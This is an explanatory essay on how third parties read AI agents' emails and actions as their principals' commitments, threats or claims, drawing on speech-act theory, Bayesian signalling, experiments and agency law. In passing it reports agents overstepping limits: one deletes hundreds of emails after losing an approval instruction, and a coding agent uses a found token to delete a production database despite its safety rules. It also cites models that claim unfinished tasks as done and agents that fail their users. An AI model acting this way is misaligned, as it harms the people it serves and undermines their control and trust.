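# When an AI agent's actions are read as its principal's intentions

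## How an agent's act comes to speak for its principal

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for someone, for example by sending emails, placing orders, booking rooms or filing complaints. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A third party is anyone else who receives or observes the act, such as a shop or a landlord. Computer scientists have mostly studied the agent and its user as a pair. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), lawyers have always had to deal with all three parties, because people appoint agents to do business with somebody else.

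A third party, such as a supplier who gets an email from an agent, cannot see what the principal asked for or what limits she set. He has to work out from the message what she means to do. This usually works well enough, but when it doesn't, she may appear to have promised, threatened or asserted something she never thought of.

In an invented example, an office manager tells her AI agent to find a good price for 200 chairs and keep it open while she compares suppliers. She allows it to ask for quotes and holds but not to buy. The agent finds a suitable chair and emails the supplier: "Please hold 200 chairs at £60 each for us until Friday." The supplier takes this as an order worth £12,000, so he pulls the chairs from sale, turns another buyer away and books a lorry. The manager, who has not read the email, believes she has until Friday to decide.

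This could realistically happen when an agent places a hold. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, lists placing holds among the ways AI agents create expectations in outsiders and lead them to rely on those expectations. The paper also warns against taking the word "agent" too literally. The word describes the software's job rather than its legal status, since the software cannot own property, form agreements or pay damages, and it follows rules from the firms that trained and deployed it as well as from its user. The person typing is also not always the principal. Someone who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is, at best, the third party.

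### Commitments, threats and claims

A commitment is an act that others take to bind the principal to do something later. "We will take 200 chairs and pay on delivery" is an explicit commitment. An agent can also commit its principal implicitly, by sending the supplier a delivery address and a purchase order number without saying that the principal will buy.

A threat is an act that others take to mean that the principal will penalize a third party that does not comply. "Deliver by Friday or we close our account" is an explicit threat. Copying the firm's solicitor into a polite email about a late delivery may come across as one too.

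A claim is an act that others take as the principal asserting that something is true. The agent might write "We are a registered charity", or ask for the charity discount, which implies the same thing.

Researchers who study multi-agent systems have a compact notation for commitments. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a commitment as four entries: who owes, to whom, what action, and on what condition. In the chairs example, if the agent asked for a hold and the supplier agreed, the supplier owes the manager 200 chairs at £60 each, on condition that she says yes by Friday. She owes nothing. If the agent placed an order, she owes the supplier £12,000 once the chairs arrive. So the two readings of the email reverse who is the debtor and who is the creditor.

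It also matters who can cancel a commitment. In the scheme that Wei and colleagues use, only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the operator's policy, can release one. Under the supplier's reading, the manager cannot undo the order just by changing her mind. Current models don't apply this rule reliably. In a simulated workplace chat, an agent promised one colleague to do a task, and another colleague then told it not to bother. With no policy on who may cancel, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph rule prevented most of these errors in the larger models. However, the agent made these promises to the team it served, so the results may not apply to promises made to outsiders in the principal's name.

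*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws that line explicitly. It studies agents that promise things they have no means of doing, and it leaves out emails that an agent drafts for its user, since such text carries no commitment of the agent's own. That seems right, and it implies that any commitment in the email is the user's. The paper does count sentences like "A colleague will call you back", which it classes as empty when the agent has no way of passing the job on. A customer who reads that sentence on a company's support page, however, will probably think the company has promised him a phone call.

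Weaker models often produce such sentences. Tang and colleagues asked four small open-weight models to do something at a later time, without giving them tools or information about what the software could do. In 45.9% of responses, the models promised something impossible or reported it as already done. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of responses.

### How doing something can amount to promising or warning

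The idea that people do things by speaking goes back, in its modern form, to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Somebody who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) remarks that a person can also bet without words, by putting a coin in a betting machine. An agent that clicks "reserve" on a website is doing something similar.

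Philosophers call these speech acts, and they distinguish an utterance's content, which is what the words literally mean, from its force, which is how the speaker means the hearer to take them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat, all with the same content. The agent's email, "Please hold 200 chairs at £60 each for us until Friday", might likewise be a request for a favour, a formal reservation or a clumsy purchase order. The supplier has to choose the explanation that seems best, and in his trade a person who names a quantity, a price and a date usually wants to buy.

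Threats are especially prone to this. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the American philosopher John Searle groups threats with promises because both express an intention to do something. People say "I promise", but nobody says "I hereby threaten". Searle tentatively suggests that the word "threaten" implies disapproval, which people avoid expressing about their own acts. Whatever the reason, people tend to phrase threats as information or advice. An agent can therefore make a threat without using any word that would alert its principal, or state a fact that the other side takes as a threat.

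Austin would not accept the manager's defence that she never meant to order anything. In Euripides' play, Hippolytus pleads that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. Austin answers that a promise made without the intention to keep it is still a promise, though one made in bad faith, and that "our word is our bond". Otherwise, bigamists and gamblers who refuse to pay could use the same excuse.

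Unlike Hippolytus, the manager did not say the words herself. On the usual account, a speech act requires a speaker who means something by it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a man who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has promised nothing. From the manager's side, an email she neither wrote nor read looks rather like sleep-talk. But she set the agent to work writing to suppliers, whereas the sleeper did not send anyone to talk for him. A listener can also see that the sleeper is asleep, while the supplier has no comparable sign that the manager did not mean the email. On balance, her position seems closer to Hippolytus's than to the sleeper's.

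The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Forms of Talk* (1981) describes the manager's position better because it splits the speaker into three roles that need not belong to one person. The animator produces the sounds or the text, the author chooses the words, and the principal is "committed to what the words say". A politician who reads out a speechwriter's text is animator and principal but not author. In the chair email, the software is both animator and author, and the manager is only the principal, though the supplier may well assume that she is all three.

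Goffman also sorts hearers into types, such as the person addressed and the overhearer. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, objects that this static list misses how hearers interpret talk as it unfolds and help to shape it. In Goodwin's example, a woman called Ann tells friends at dinner how her husband Don, visiting a couple in their new house, asked whether they had picked the wallpaper or been forced to accept it. Her laughter as she quotes him presents the question as a dreadful insult. Don, sitting beside her, laughs along and afterwards protests that he said it "so innocuously". The people at the table could still argue about what Don had done, well after he asked the question. The office manager can't protest as Don did, because she is absent when the supplier decides what her email meant. If he replies "Confirmed" and the agent answers "Great, thank you", he will feel even surer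 of his reading.

### Four things that can come apart

When an agent acts for someone, four things should agree: what the principal wanted, what the agent had permission to do, what it did, and what the third party understood. Any of these can differ from the others, and the results depend on which one does. The last row below shows the case as first described.

| The manager wanted | The agent had permission to | The agent wrote | The supplier understood | What goes wrong |
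|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices to compare | Place orders up to £15,000 | "We'll take 200 at £60" | An order | She has bought chairs she did not want, although the agent kept within its limits and the supplier read it correctly |
| A hold | Write to suppliers only after she approves each draft | Nothing yet | Nothing | The draft sits in her queue and the chairs go to another buyer |
| A hold | Ask for holds, never buy | "We'll take 200 at £60" | An order | The agent broke its limits, and the supplier has no way of knowing |
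| A hold | Ask for holds, never buy | "Please hold 200 at £60 until Friday" | An order | The agent did what she wanted and she still faces an invoice |

Gaps between what a principal wants and what an agent is permitted to do are hard to avoid, because nobody can write down every constraint in advance. Riedl and Desai give the example of telling an assistant to send a document by overnight mail without saying which carrier to use. A human assistant fills in the rest from what he reasonably understands the job to need. Software does this less reliably. One of Riedl and Desai's real cases is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Tighter permissions have a drawback too, because users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges this problem and describes settings under which an agent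 may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation.

An agent can also break a limit that its principal stated clearly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to do nothing in her inbox until she approved. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the inbox was so large that the program condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. It then deleted or archived hundreds of emails. This affected only her own inbox, so outsiders saw nothing they could mistake for her intentions. If it had sent hundreds of replies instead, each recipient would have received a message from Yue's address and had no reason to doubt it. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*,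 imagines a similar but costlier error, in which an agent working for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant.

The misread hold is hard to detect because the agent's log will match the manager's instructions, and the only sign of trouble is what the supplier does next. Li also relays a report of an OpenClaw agent that escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened its investigation. The source, a company blog, gives too little detail to show what the policyholder wanted or had allowed. Still, the report suggests that an insurer may respond to an agent's pressure much as it would to the customer's.

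In all these cases, the third party can observe only what the agent did. The law partly allows for this through apparent authority, which is authority that a third party reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did.

### What is new compared with a human assistant

Human assistants also overstep and get misunderstood, and businesses have lived with that for centuries. But human assistants bring a good deal of unstated caution to the job. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* illustrates this with the phrase "confirm before acting", which a human assistant takes as a reason to pause and check in.

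The most obvious difference is scale. An assistant with a phone might ask three suppliers to hold chairs, while an agent can ask a hundred in a morning. If only ten of them take the request as an order, the manager appears to have bought 2,000 chairs for £120,000. The exchange can also be too quick for anyone to question whether the request was really an order. If the supplier uses software too, the request, confirmation and thanks may all go through within a minute.

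An agent's wording can also make a request seem more official than it is. A hurried human assistant might write "Sorry to ask, could you hang on to 200 of these till Friday while she decides?", and the supplier can tell from the apology and "while she decides" that the buyer hasn't committed. A language model is more likely to write "We would like to reserve 200 units at £60 per unit until close of business on Friday." That sounds like a purchasing department, and a supplier could reasonably suppose that someone senior had approved it.

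Often no human has seen the message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents running on the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. A human appeared to be involved in some way in only 73% of them, and even then may not have read each email. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. These figures are a rough guide because Anthropic's own model classified the actions, some customers may have had reviewers whom Anthropic could not see, and nearly half the actions were software engineering rather than office correspondence.

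People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were watching and stepping in when needed. This is a sensible way to supervise code, because a programmer can usually undo a change. It would help the office manager much less, because the supplier would already have read the email by the time she stepped in.

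## Predicting how an act will be read

Anyone predicting how the supplier will read the office manager's email should do so before the agent sends it, because he will have decided what it means by the time he replies. He will have the email, some memory of her firm and a good idea of how furniture buyers behave. He will not have her instructions to the agent, so the prediction should not rely on them either.

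A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down everything the recipient will be able to observe. This includes the timing, the sender's address, earlier correspondence and anything the agent does besides writing.
2. List the reasons that someone in the principal's position might have for acting this way.
3. For each reason, estimate how likely it was before the act, and how often it would lead to an act like this one.
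4. Compare the reason that comes out on top with what the principal really wants, and work out what the recipient will do if he believes it.
5. If that would cost either side something, reword the act or ask the principal first.

The agent, a second model or the manager herself can go through these steps. An agent that asks a hundred suppliers for a hold sends much the same email to all of them, so one check is enough for the batch, except for any suppliers with whom the firm has a history.

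### Behaviour that nobody meant as a message

The recipient can observe an agent's behaviour as well as its words, though most people who try to list these observations include only the words. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave a good reason to consider behaviour in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which separates signals from indices. A signal has an agreed meaning, like a diplomatic note or the sentence "We intend to buy", and a liar can send one as easily as an honest person. An index is behaviour that observers trust because it seems hard to fake. Snyder's profile of his Columbia colleague, *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly to fake or "too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up". Scholars now usually call signals cheap talk and indices costly signals.

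Shopkeepers use indices all the time. A shopkeeper takes a reply within a minute as a sign that a buyer is keen, and if she looks at the same chair six times in a day, he infers that she is probably close to buying. If she doesn't reply when he writes "I'll put these aside unless I hear otherwise", he assumes she is happy with that. These inferences work because a person has limited time and is unlikely to spend it on chairs she does not want.

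An AI agent has no such limit. It can load the product page forty times a day just to check the price, and it routinely answers in eight seconds at three in the morning. Its silence may only mean that a draft is waiting for approval. So the behaviour tells the supplier very little, but if he doesn't know he is dealing with software, he will read it as he always has. Approving drafts won't help the manager, since none of this behaviour appears in a draft. Telling the supplier "We check prices automatically" would help more.

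She also shouldn't count on the supplier to think of an innocent explanation himself. Snyder reports that, in Jervis's later work, decision-makers tend to see what they expect and overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes humans as hard-wired to assume intention where none exists. The supplier will often overlook the possibility that the software does that by default.

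### What the words imply

The most useful theory for the wording itself comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating with them. They expect her to say as much as the purpose requires and no more, to have grounds for what she says, to stick to the point and to be clear. When her words seem to fall short of this, they look for a further meaning that would make sense of them, which Grice called an implicature.

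His best-known example is a philosophy tutor who writes a job reference saying only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. It is obvious that the tutor knows more and that the employer wants to hear it, so the employer concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, although the letter contains no criticism.

The supplier reasons in the same way about the chairs. Nobody needs a delivery address to hold chairs in a warehouse, so he concludes that she means to have them delivered, and the address looks like a commitment. He also draws conclusions from what the email leaves out. He most needs to know whether the firm has decided to buy, so a cooperative buyer who was still undecided would probably say so. The email contains no such statement, so it looks as if she has decided.

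Grice's account assumes that somebody chose the words for a reason. An agent may include the address only because business emails often contain one, but the supplier will still look for a reason.

A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, which is usually the easiest fix. For example, an agent might write, "Please hold 200 chairs at £60 each until Friday. We have not decided whether to buy and are comparing suppliers." The second sentence is consistent with the first and makes clear that the request is not an order. This doesn't work with an explicit commitment. "We'll take 200 at £60, but we have not decided whether to buy" contradicts itself, and the supplier may well ignore the second half.

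### Putting numbers on the inference

For each possible reason, the procedure requires estimates of how likely it was beforehand and how often it would produce such an act. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two estimates. Theorists of international relations use it for the same purpose. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) reviews signalling games in which each state is unsure what the other wants and applies Bayes' rule to what it sees the other do.

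Suppose that, before any email arrives, the supplier thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that a firm like the manager's has decided to buy. If it has, it will send a message like hers with probability 0.8. If it hasn't, a human buyer will send such a message with probability only 0.05, because people who are just looking rarely name a quantity, a price and a day. For a human buyer, the rule gives:

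P(decided, given the email) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.80

An AI agent working for an undecided firm sends such messages far more readily, say with probability 0.3. It costs the agent nothing to ask, and its wording tends to sound official. Everything else stays the same:

P(decided, given the email) = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 0.40

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 200 have decided to buy, and 160 of those send the email. Of the 800 undecided firms, 40 send it if humans do the writing and 240 if agents do. So four out of five emails written by humans come from firms that have decided to buy, compared with two out of five written by agents.

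These figures are invented, but it is reasonable to think agents are the noisier source. Besides the cases in the previous section, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) cites findings that agents serve their users worse when dealing with other agents and can fail to stay loyal to the user they represent.

A supplier who doesn't know that an AI wrote the email will read too much into it. He will think there is an 80% chance that the firm has decided to buy, when the right figure is 40%. His reasoning would be correct for the human buyers he is used to. If 400 such emails reach suppliers like him, they will expect 320 sales but make only 160.

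The other lesson is that these emails also hurt a principal who does want the chairs. Once suppliers know that agents send them freely, her message raises a supplier's estimate of the probability that she wants the chairs only to 0.40, and a busy supplier may sell to someone else. She loses credibility because of what other people's agents do, even if her own is careful. Walsh describes a similar problem in the Cold War. The Soviet Union gave up little by proposing to stop nuclear testing in 1985, and the proposals barely changed American opinion, whereas the withdrawal from Afghanistan did change it. The manager could similarly show that she is serious by paying a deposit, which an undecided buyer would be unlikely to do.

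The starting probability matters as much as the message. Walsh makes this point about hawks and doves, who can draw different conclusions from the same foreign gesture because they began with different beliefs. The table applies the same figures to three suppliers who receive the same email.

| What the supplier knew beforehand | Probability before the email | After it, from a human | After it, from an AI agent |
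|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is a stranger and few firms are buying | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| The case worked out above | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The firm buys chairs every August, and it is August | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

So a regular supplier will probably take the email as an order even if he knows software wrote it. This is why one check per batch isn't enough for recipients who know the firm.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

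When someone misreads an act, it helps to know which belief was wrong. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that lead states into conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or is capable of. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the adversary does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or about how much it currently trusts you.

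Their example is the rivalry between Athens and Sparta. Sparta mistrusted Athens if it was unsure whether the Athenian leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It could have misperceived Athens if a low-level Athenian commander acted more aggressively than those leaders wished and Sparta attributed his action to them. A misunderstanding could have arisen if Athens built up its navy to preserve the status quo and wrongly assumed that Sparta saw it that way.

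An AI agent is in much the same position as the low-level commander. The supplier can read the email, but he can't easily tell what the firm behind it did, because the agent comes between them and adds its own emphasis. The commander at least knew that he was being aggressive, whereas we can't assume that an agent would recognize adding a delivery address as aggressive.

All three kinds of uncertainty can affect the chair order, and two of them appear in the calculation above. Mistrust corresponds to the 0.2, the supplier's doubt about whether the firm wants chairs at all. Misperception affects the 0.05 or the 0.3, the rate at which an undecided firm sends an email that looks like an order. Misunderstanding does not appear in the supplier's calculation because it is the manager's mistaken belief that he has noted a hold.

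The remedies therefore differ. A good payment record may reduce mistrust, but it won't help if the agent words its holds like orders; that problem needs clearer wording. To clear up a misunderstanding, someone has to find out what the supplier thinks. The agent could ask him, "Have you recorded this as a hold or an order?"

Misunderstandings are also harder to notice because each side finds its own reading obvious. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention the Chinese defence minister's 2022 statement that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. American listeners heard an escalation, while the Chinese side maintained he had only restated existing policy.

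### The thumbs-up case

A Canadian farmer's text message is a reasonable test of the procedure because several courts have ruled on what it meant. According to Justice Keene's judgment in *South West Terminal Ltd. v. Achter Land & Cattle Ltd* (2023), Kent Mickleborough, a grain buyer in Saskatchewan, spoke on the phone to a farmer called Chris Achter in March 2021 about buying flax. Mickleborough then signed a contract for 87 tonnes at $17 a bushel, for delivery in November, and texted Achter a photo of it with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji. He never delivered the flax, and by the end of November the price had reached $41 a bushel.

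Achter said he meant only that the message had arrived. Predicting how Mickleborough would read the reply starts with what Mickleborough could observe. He had spoken by phone with Achter, who, on the account the judge preferred, agreed to the quantity and price. The two had also made earlier deals by text. In 2020, Mickleborough sent photos of three durum wheat contracts with nearly the same request. Achter answered "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and delivered the wheat each time.

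The emoji could plausibly mean either that Achter accepted the contract or that he was acknowledging the text. Acceptance was already likely after the phone call, and Achter's earlier short replies had reliably meant acceptance, so the emoji would have made it more likely still. Grice's account also supports acceptance, because a reply to "please confirm" normally confirms. We would expect someone who had only received the contract to add that he would read it later.

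So the procedure predicts acceptance, and Keene also found acceptance. He held that Achter's private meaning did not decide the matter: "It is what the informed objective bystander would understand." The farm company had to pay $82,200.21, the difference between the two prices on 87 tonnes.

Achter's one decent argument was that the earlier deals were for grain he had already harvested, whereas this flax had yet to grow, and that for such crops he always insisted on a clause excusing him if the harvest failed. That would make the wheat contracts a poorer guide. However, he admitted that he had never mentioned this to Mickleborough, so the buyer could not have observed it. Keene also noted that Achter hardly raised the contract again, apart from a brief conversation in September about a possible crop failure. This silence was an index, though Achter did not intend it as a message.

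The Supreme Court of Canada's summary in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025) explains that the provincial appeal court judges all agreed that the parties had reached a deal. They split over whether an emoji could count as the signature that the sale of goods statute required, and the majority held that it could. In July 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. According to a passage quoted in Goldman's *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*, the majority's test was how Achter used the emoji "in the eyes of an objective observer". The majority did not hold that a thumbs-up always means "I agree". Goldman adds that a court might have been less sure if the two men had never dealt with each other before.

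This is an easy test, because the outcome was known in advance and the past dealings were unusually tidy, but it still points to a problem for AI agents. When an agent takes over an email account, recipients will read its messages according to what the owner's phrases have come to mean. If the manager had asked this supplier for a "hold" four times before and paid for the chairs every time, the supplier would read the word as an order. An agent that sees only today's task can't know this, so it needs access to the old correspondence to predict how a regular supplier will read a request.

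### Whether people blame the user for what the agent does

The procedure assumes that outsiders attribute an agent's acts to the person behind it. Experiments suggest that they partly do, depending on who they think chose the method.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American participants one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI also sets the goal. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100.

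| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's share of the blame fell sharply once the AI picked the method, but stayed at around 50 even when the AI also picked the goal. In further experiments, the user also got less blame when the story included more parties to consider. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its steps, blame on a user who had asked only for money dropped to 28.2.

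The participants knew from the story exactly who had decided what, but the supplier does not have this information. He will probably assume that the firm chose the wording, and if so, his view of the manager should be closer to the first row than to the second. The study also measures blame for a crime, so it is better evidence about who takes the blame after a mistake than about how a recipient reads an ordinary message, such as one suggesting that a firm wants chairs.

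Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) use a closer parallel to the chair calculation in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They asked 119 people to imagine a message from a friend called John, who either apologised or blamed them after a neighbourhood event went badly. Half the messages carried a label saying AI had helped write them. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write such a message. Dividing the "warm" rating by the sum of the two gives a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way about John's warmth. By Bayes' rule, the score is the probability that John is warm for someone who initially thought him equally likely to be warm or cold.

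The AI label lowered the apology's score from 0.75 to 0.50, which means the apology no longer gave any information about warmth. The score for blame also moved to 0.50, from 0.39, but that change was not statistically significant by itself. In a second study with 280 people, the label made John seem less warm when he apologised or said thank you, and made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed. For an agent's principal, this would mean that an AI label reliably weakens an apology, but nobody has shown that it softens an accusation.

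Khadpe and colleagues conclude that recipients treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence about the sender, but do not think worse of him for using AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), however, summarises experiments in which recipients took disclosed AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. In either case, John had used AI as a writing aid and presumably read the result. The manager did not read hers, so these findings may not apply to her.

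People may also treat a principal worse just for using an agent. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 Americans play a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two of them can settle the split. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although every player was human. In mixed groups, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those labelled "Human" (£0.725 against £0.879). More of this gap came from worse terms in deals that included them than from being left out of deals.

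In half the experiment, the AI players were presented as independent. In the other half, participants learned that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent, so that a person stood to gain or lose. Participants were not much fairer in that case. The gap was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 for independent AI, though the study can't rule out a small difference between the two. So an outsider may hold the manager responsible for her agent's words and still offer her less than he would have in person.

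### Will recipients learn to discount agents?

This problem may partly solve itself. People learned to ignore spam and automatic replies, and suppliers will probably learn that an agent's "please hold" means very little. The results on John's apology suggest that people already discount words when they know AI helped write them, and people are unlikely to keep treating an eight-second reply as a sign of eagerness for long.

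But the supplier can give less weight to agents' emails only if he can tell which ones they wrote. Without a label, he has to give less weight to all of them. If agents send half of the enquiries from both decided and undecided firms, his best estimate for any email like the manager's is about 0.53, when it should be 0.80 for a human buyer and 0.40 for an agent. Learning alone won't let him tell the two groups apart, though whether agents should have to identify themselves is a separate question.

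Even a supplier who discounts the email perfectly may act on it. Suppose a real order would earn him £2,000, and setting the chairs aside for nothing would cost him £500. Holding them is worthwhile if the probability of an order is above 0.2. At 0.40 he expects to come out £500 ahead, so he pulls the chairs from sale, as he would have at 0.80. The email has the same effect on him and on the buyer he turns away, even though he now thinks the manager probably won't order.

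Learning may also be slow or go wrong. A supplier finds out what an agent's email meant only when the sale succeeds or fails, and the next version of the model may write differently. In the bargaining game, the partners labelled AI were human and bargained like everyone else. Players had ten rounds with the same partners to notice the similarity, but Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that the gap narrowed. Ten short rounds are weak evidence of what people in a trade would learn over several years, but they show that a discount can persist without any real difference in behaviour.

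A recipient who discounts an AI agent's message may still hold it against the principal. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of a fatal error, such as shooting down an aircraft, when an AI-directed system makes it than when a human does. They apparently want to punish the rival for handing the decision to a machine. A supplier with 200 unsold chairs has far less at stake, but he could also blame a firm for letting software write to him without reading what it sends.

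## When the law holds the principal to the agent's act

If the supplier delivers 200 chairs and the manager refuses to pay, he may sue her firm for the £12,000. As in the thumbs-up case, the court will ask how a reasonable person in his position would have read the message. It will also have to decide whether the firm must answer for words that its software wrote. It helps to take the legal questions in this order:

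1. Whose act is it? Software cannot be a party to a contract, so someone has to connect the email to a person or firm. Lawyers call this attribution.
2. Did the principal authorise the act, or make it look as though she had?
3. Did the third party reasonably take it as a commitment and rely on it, or should something have made him check?
4. Does a rule about mistakes release the principal anyway?

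Lawyers disagree about whether authority matters. Some apply agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, and ask in every case whether the agent had authority. Others see an AI agent as a tool, like a fax machine, so they treat whatever it sends as sent by its user. For an ordinary purchase at an ordinary price, the two approaches usually lead to the same result. They can differ when an agent exceeds its limits and the third party had some reason to suspect this.

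### Authority the principal gives and authority she shows

The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. American courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. English law draws much the same distinctions.

An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, what the principal has communicated leads it to reasonably believe that she wants it to act that way. This authority covers the steps she spelled out and any others the job requires. An assistant whose job is to get quotes for chairs has authority to give the supplier the firm's phone number even if nobody mentioned it, but not to buy the chairs if the manager has ruled that out.

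Courts are not used to examining what software believes, so the obvious substitute is to ask what a sensible human assistant would have concluded from the same instructions. This test can work against a careless principal. If the manager had only typed "sort out chairs for the new office", a sensible assistant might well have thought he could buy them. In that case, the manager would have unknowingly given her agent authority to buy.

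Apparent authority protects outsiders, who can't see the principal's instructions to the agent. It has to rest on something the principal said or did, so an agent can't create it by its own assertions. A junior assistant doesn't bind his employer by introducing himself as head of purchasing. But if his employer gives him that title and the order forms, she is usually bound by his orders, even if she has privately told him to buy nothing.

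This test is awkward for AI agents because nearly everything the supplier sees comes from the agent, including the email signature. The manager contributes only the account she let the agent use and the way she treated earlier orders from it. The supplier has good grounds for believing that the agent can buy if it writes from the firm's purchasing address and she has paid for three earlier orders placed from there, but he has very little to go on if it writes from an address he has never seen.

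Access to a system can have the same effect as a job title. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes car rental software, deleted the company's production database. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent had explicit safety rules but found a token (a password that one program shows another) that allowed deletion. The cloud provider received a command with a valid token and carried it out. It could not see PocketOS's rules, just as the supplier cannot see the manager's instructions.

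The third party's belief still has to be reasonable. A £12,000 order from a firm that has never spent more than £500 probably warrants a phone call to check. English law also requires the third party to have relied on the appearance of authority, whereas the Restatement requires only the reasonable belief. The supplier should easily be able to prove reliance, since he pulled the chairs from sale and turned another buyer away.

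### Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Its drafters comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. They call programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treat an unforeseen malfunction like the failure of any other instrument. They were writing in 2006, though, and qualified that description with the words "At present".

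Samir Chopra and Laurence White took the opposite approach in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), arguing that courts should apply agency law to programs that exercise some discretion. This approach is attractive because an agent's authority has limits, so a court could release a user from a contract she would plainly never have permitted, if the other side had no good reason to think she had. A strict tool rule offers no such release, because it treats the program like a fax machine, which has no authority to exceed.

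The analogy is weak when the supplier loses. If a human agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, the principal is not bound, but the third party can normally sue the agent, who implicitly promised that he had authority. An AI agent has no money, so the supplier would have to bear the loss or look for a claim against the company that provided the software. The prospect of being sued or sacked also keeps most human agents within their authority, and there is no reason to think it has the same effect on software.

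A court could accept these objections and still use part of agency law. Apparent authority depends on what the manager did and what the supplier believed, so a judge can apply it without deciding what the software is. Actual authority and the duty of loyalty are much harder to apply to software because they depend on the agent's state of mind.

### The tool route

A US federal appeals court took the tool view in *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972). A driver had an accident after his car insurance lapsed. He then paid the premium, and the insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer, but the court held the company to the policy, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The judges traced the error to State Farm's own staff. A language model's error is harder to trace to staff, because nobody programmed the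 sentence that causes the trouble.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, made the tool view the general rule. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review, which fits the manager's software. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The official commentary describes such an agent as a tool of the person who employs it, who is generally responsible for the results. An American manager therefore couldn't escape responsibility by proving that she never read the email. Ordinary contract law determines whether the email was an order at all.

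The Act's rule on errors doesn't help her, because it protects people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software, not people whose own software makes one. For example, someone who types 20 instead of 2 on a shop's automated website can undo the order if the site gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly.

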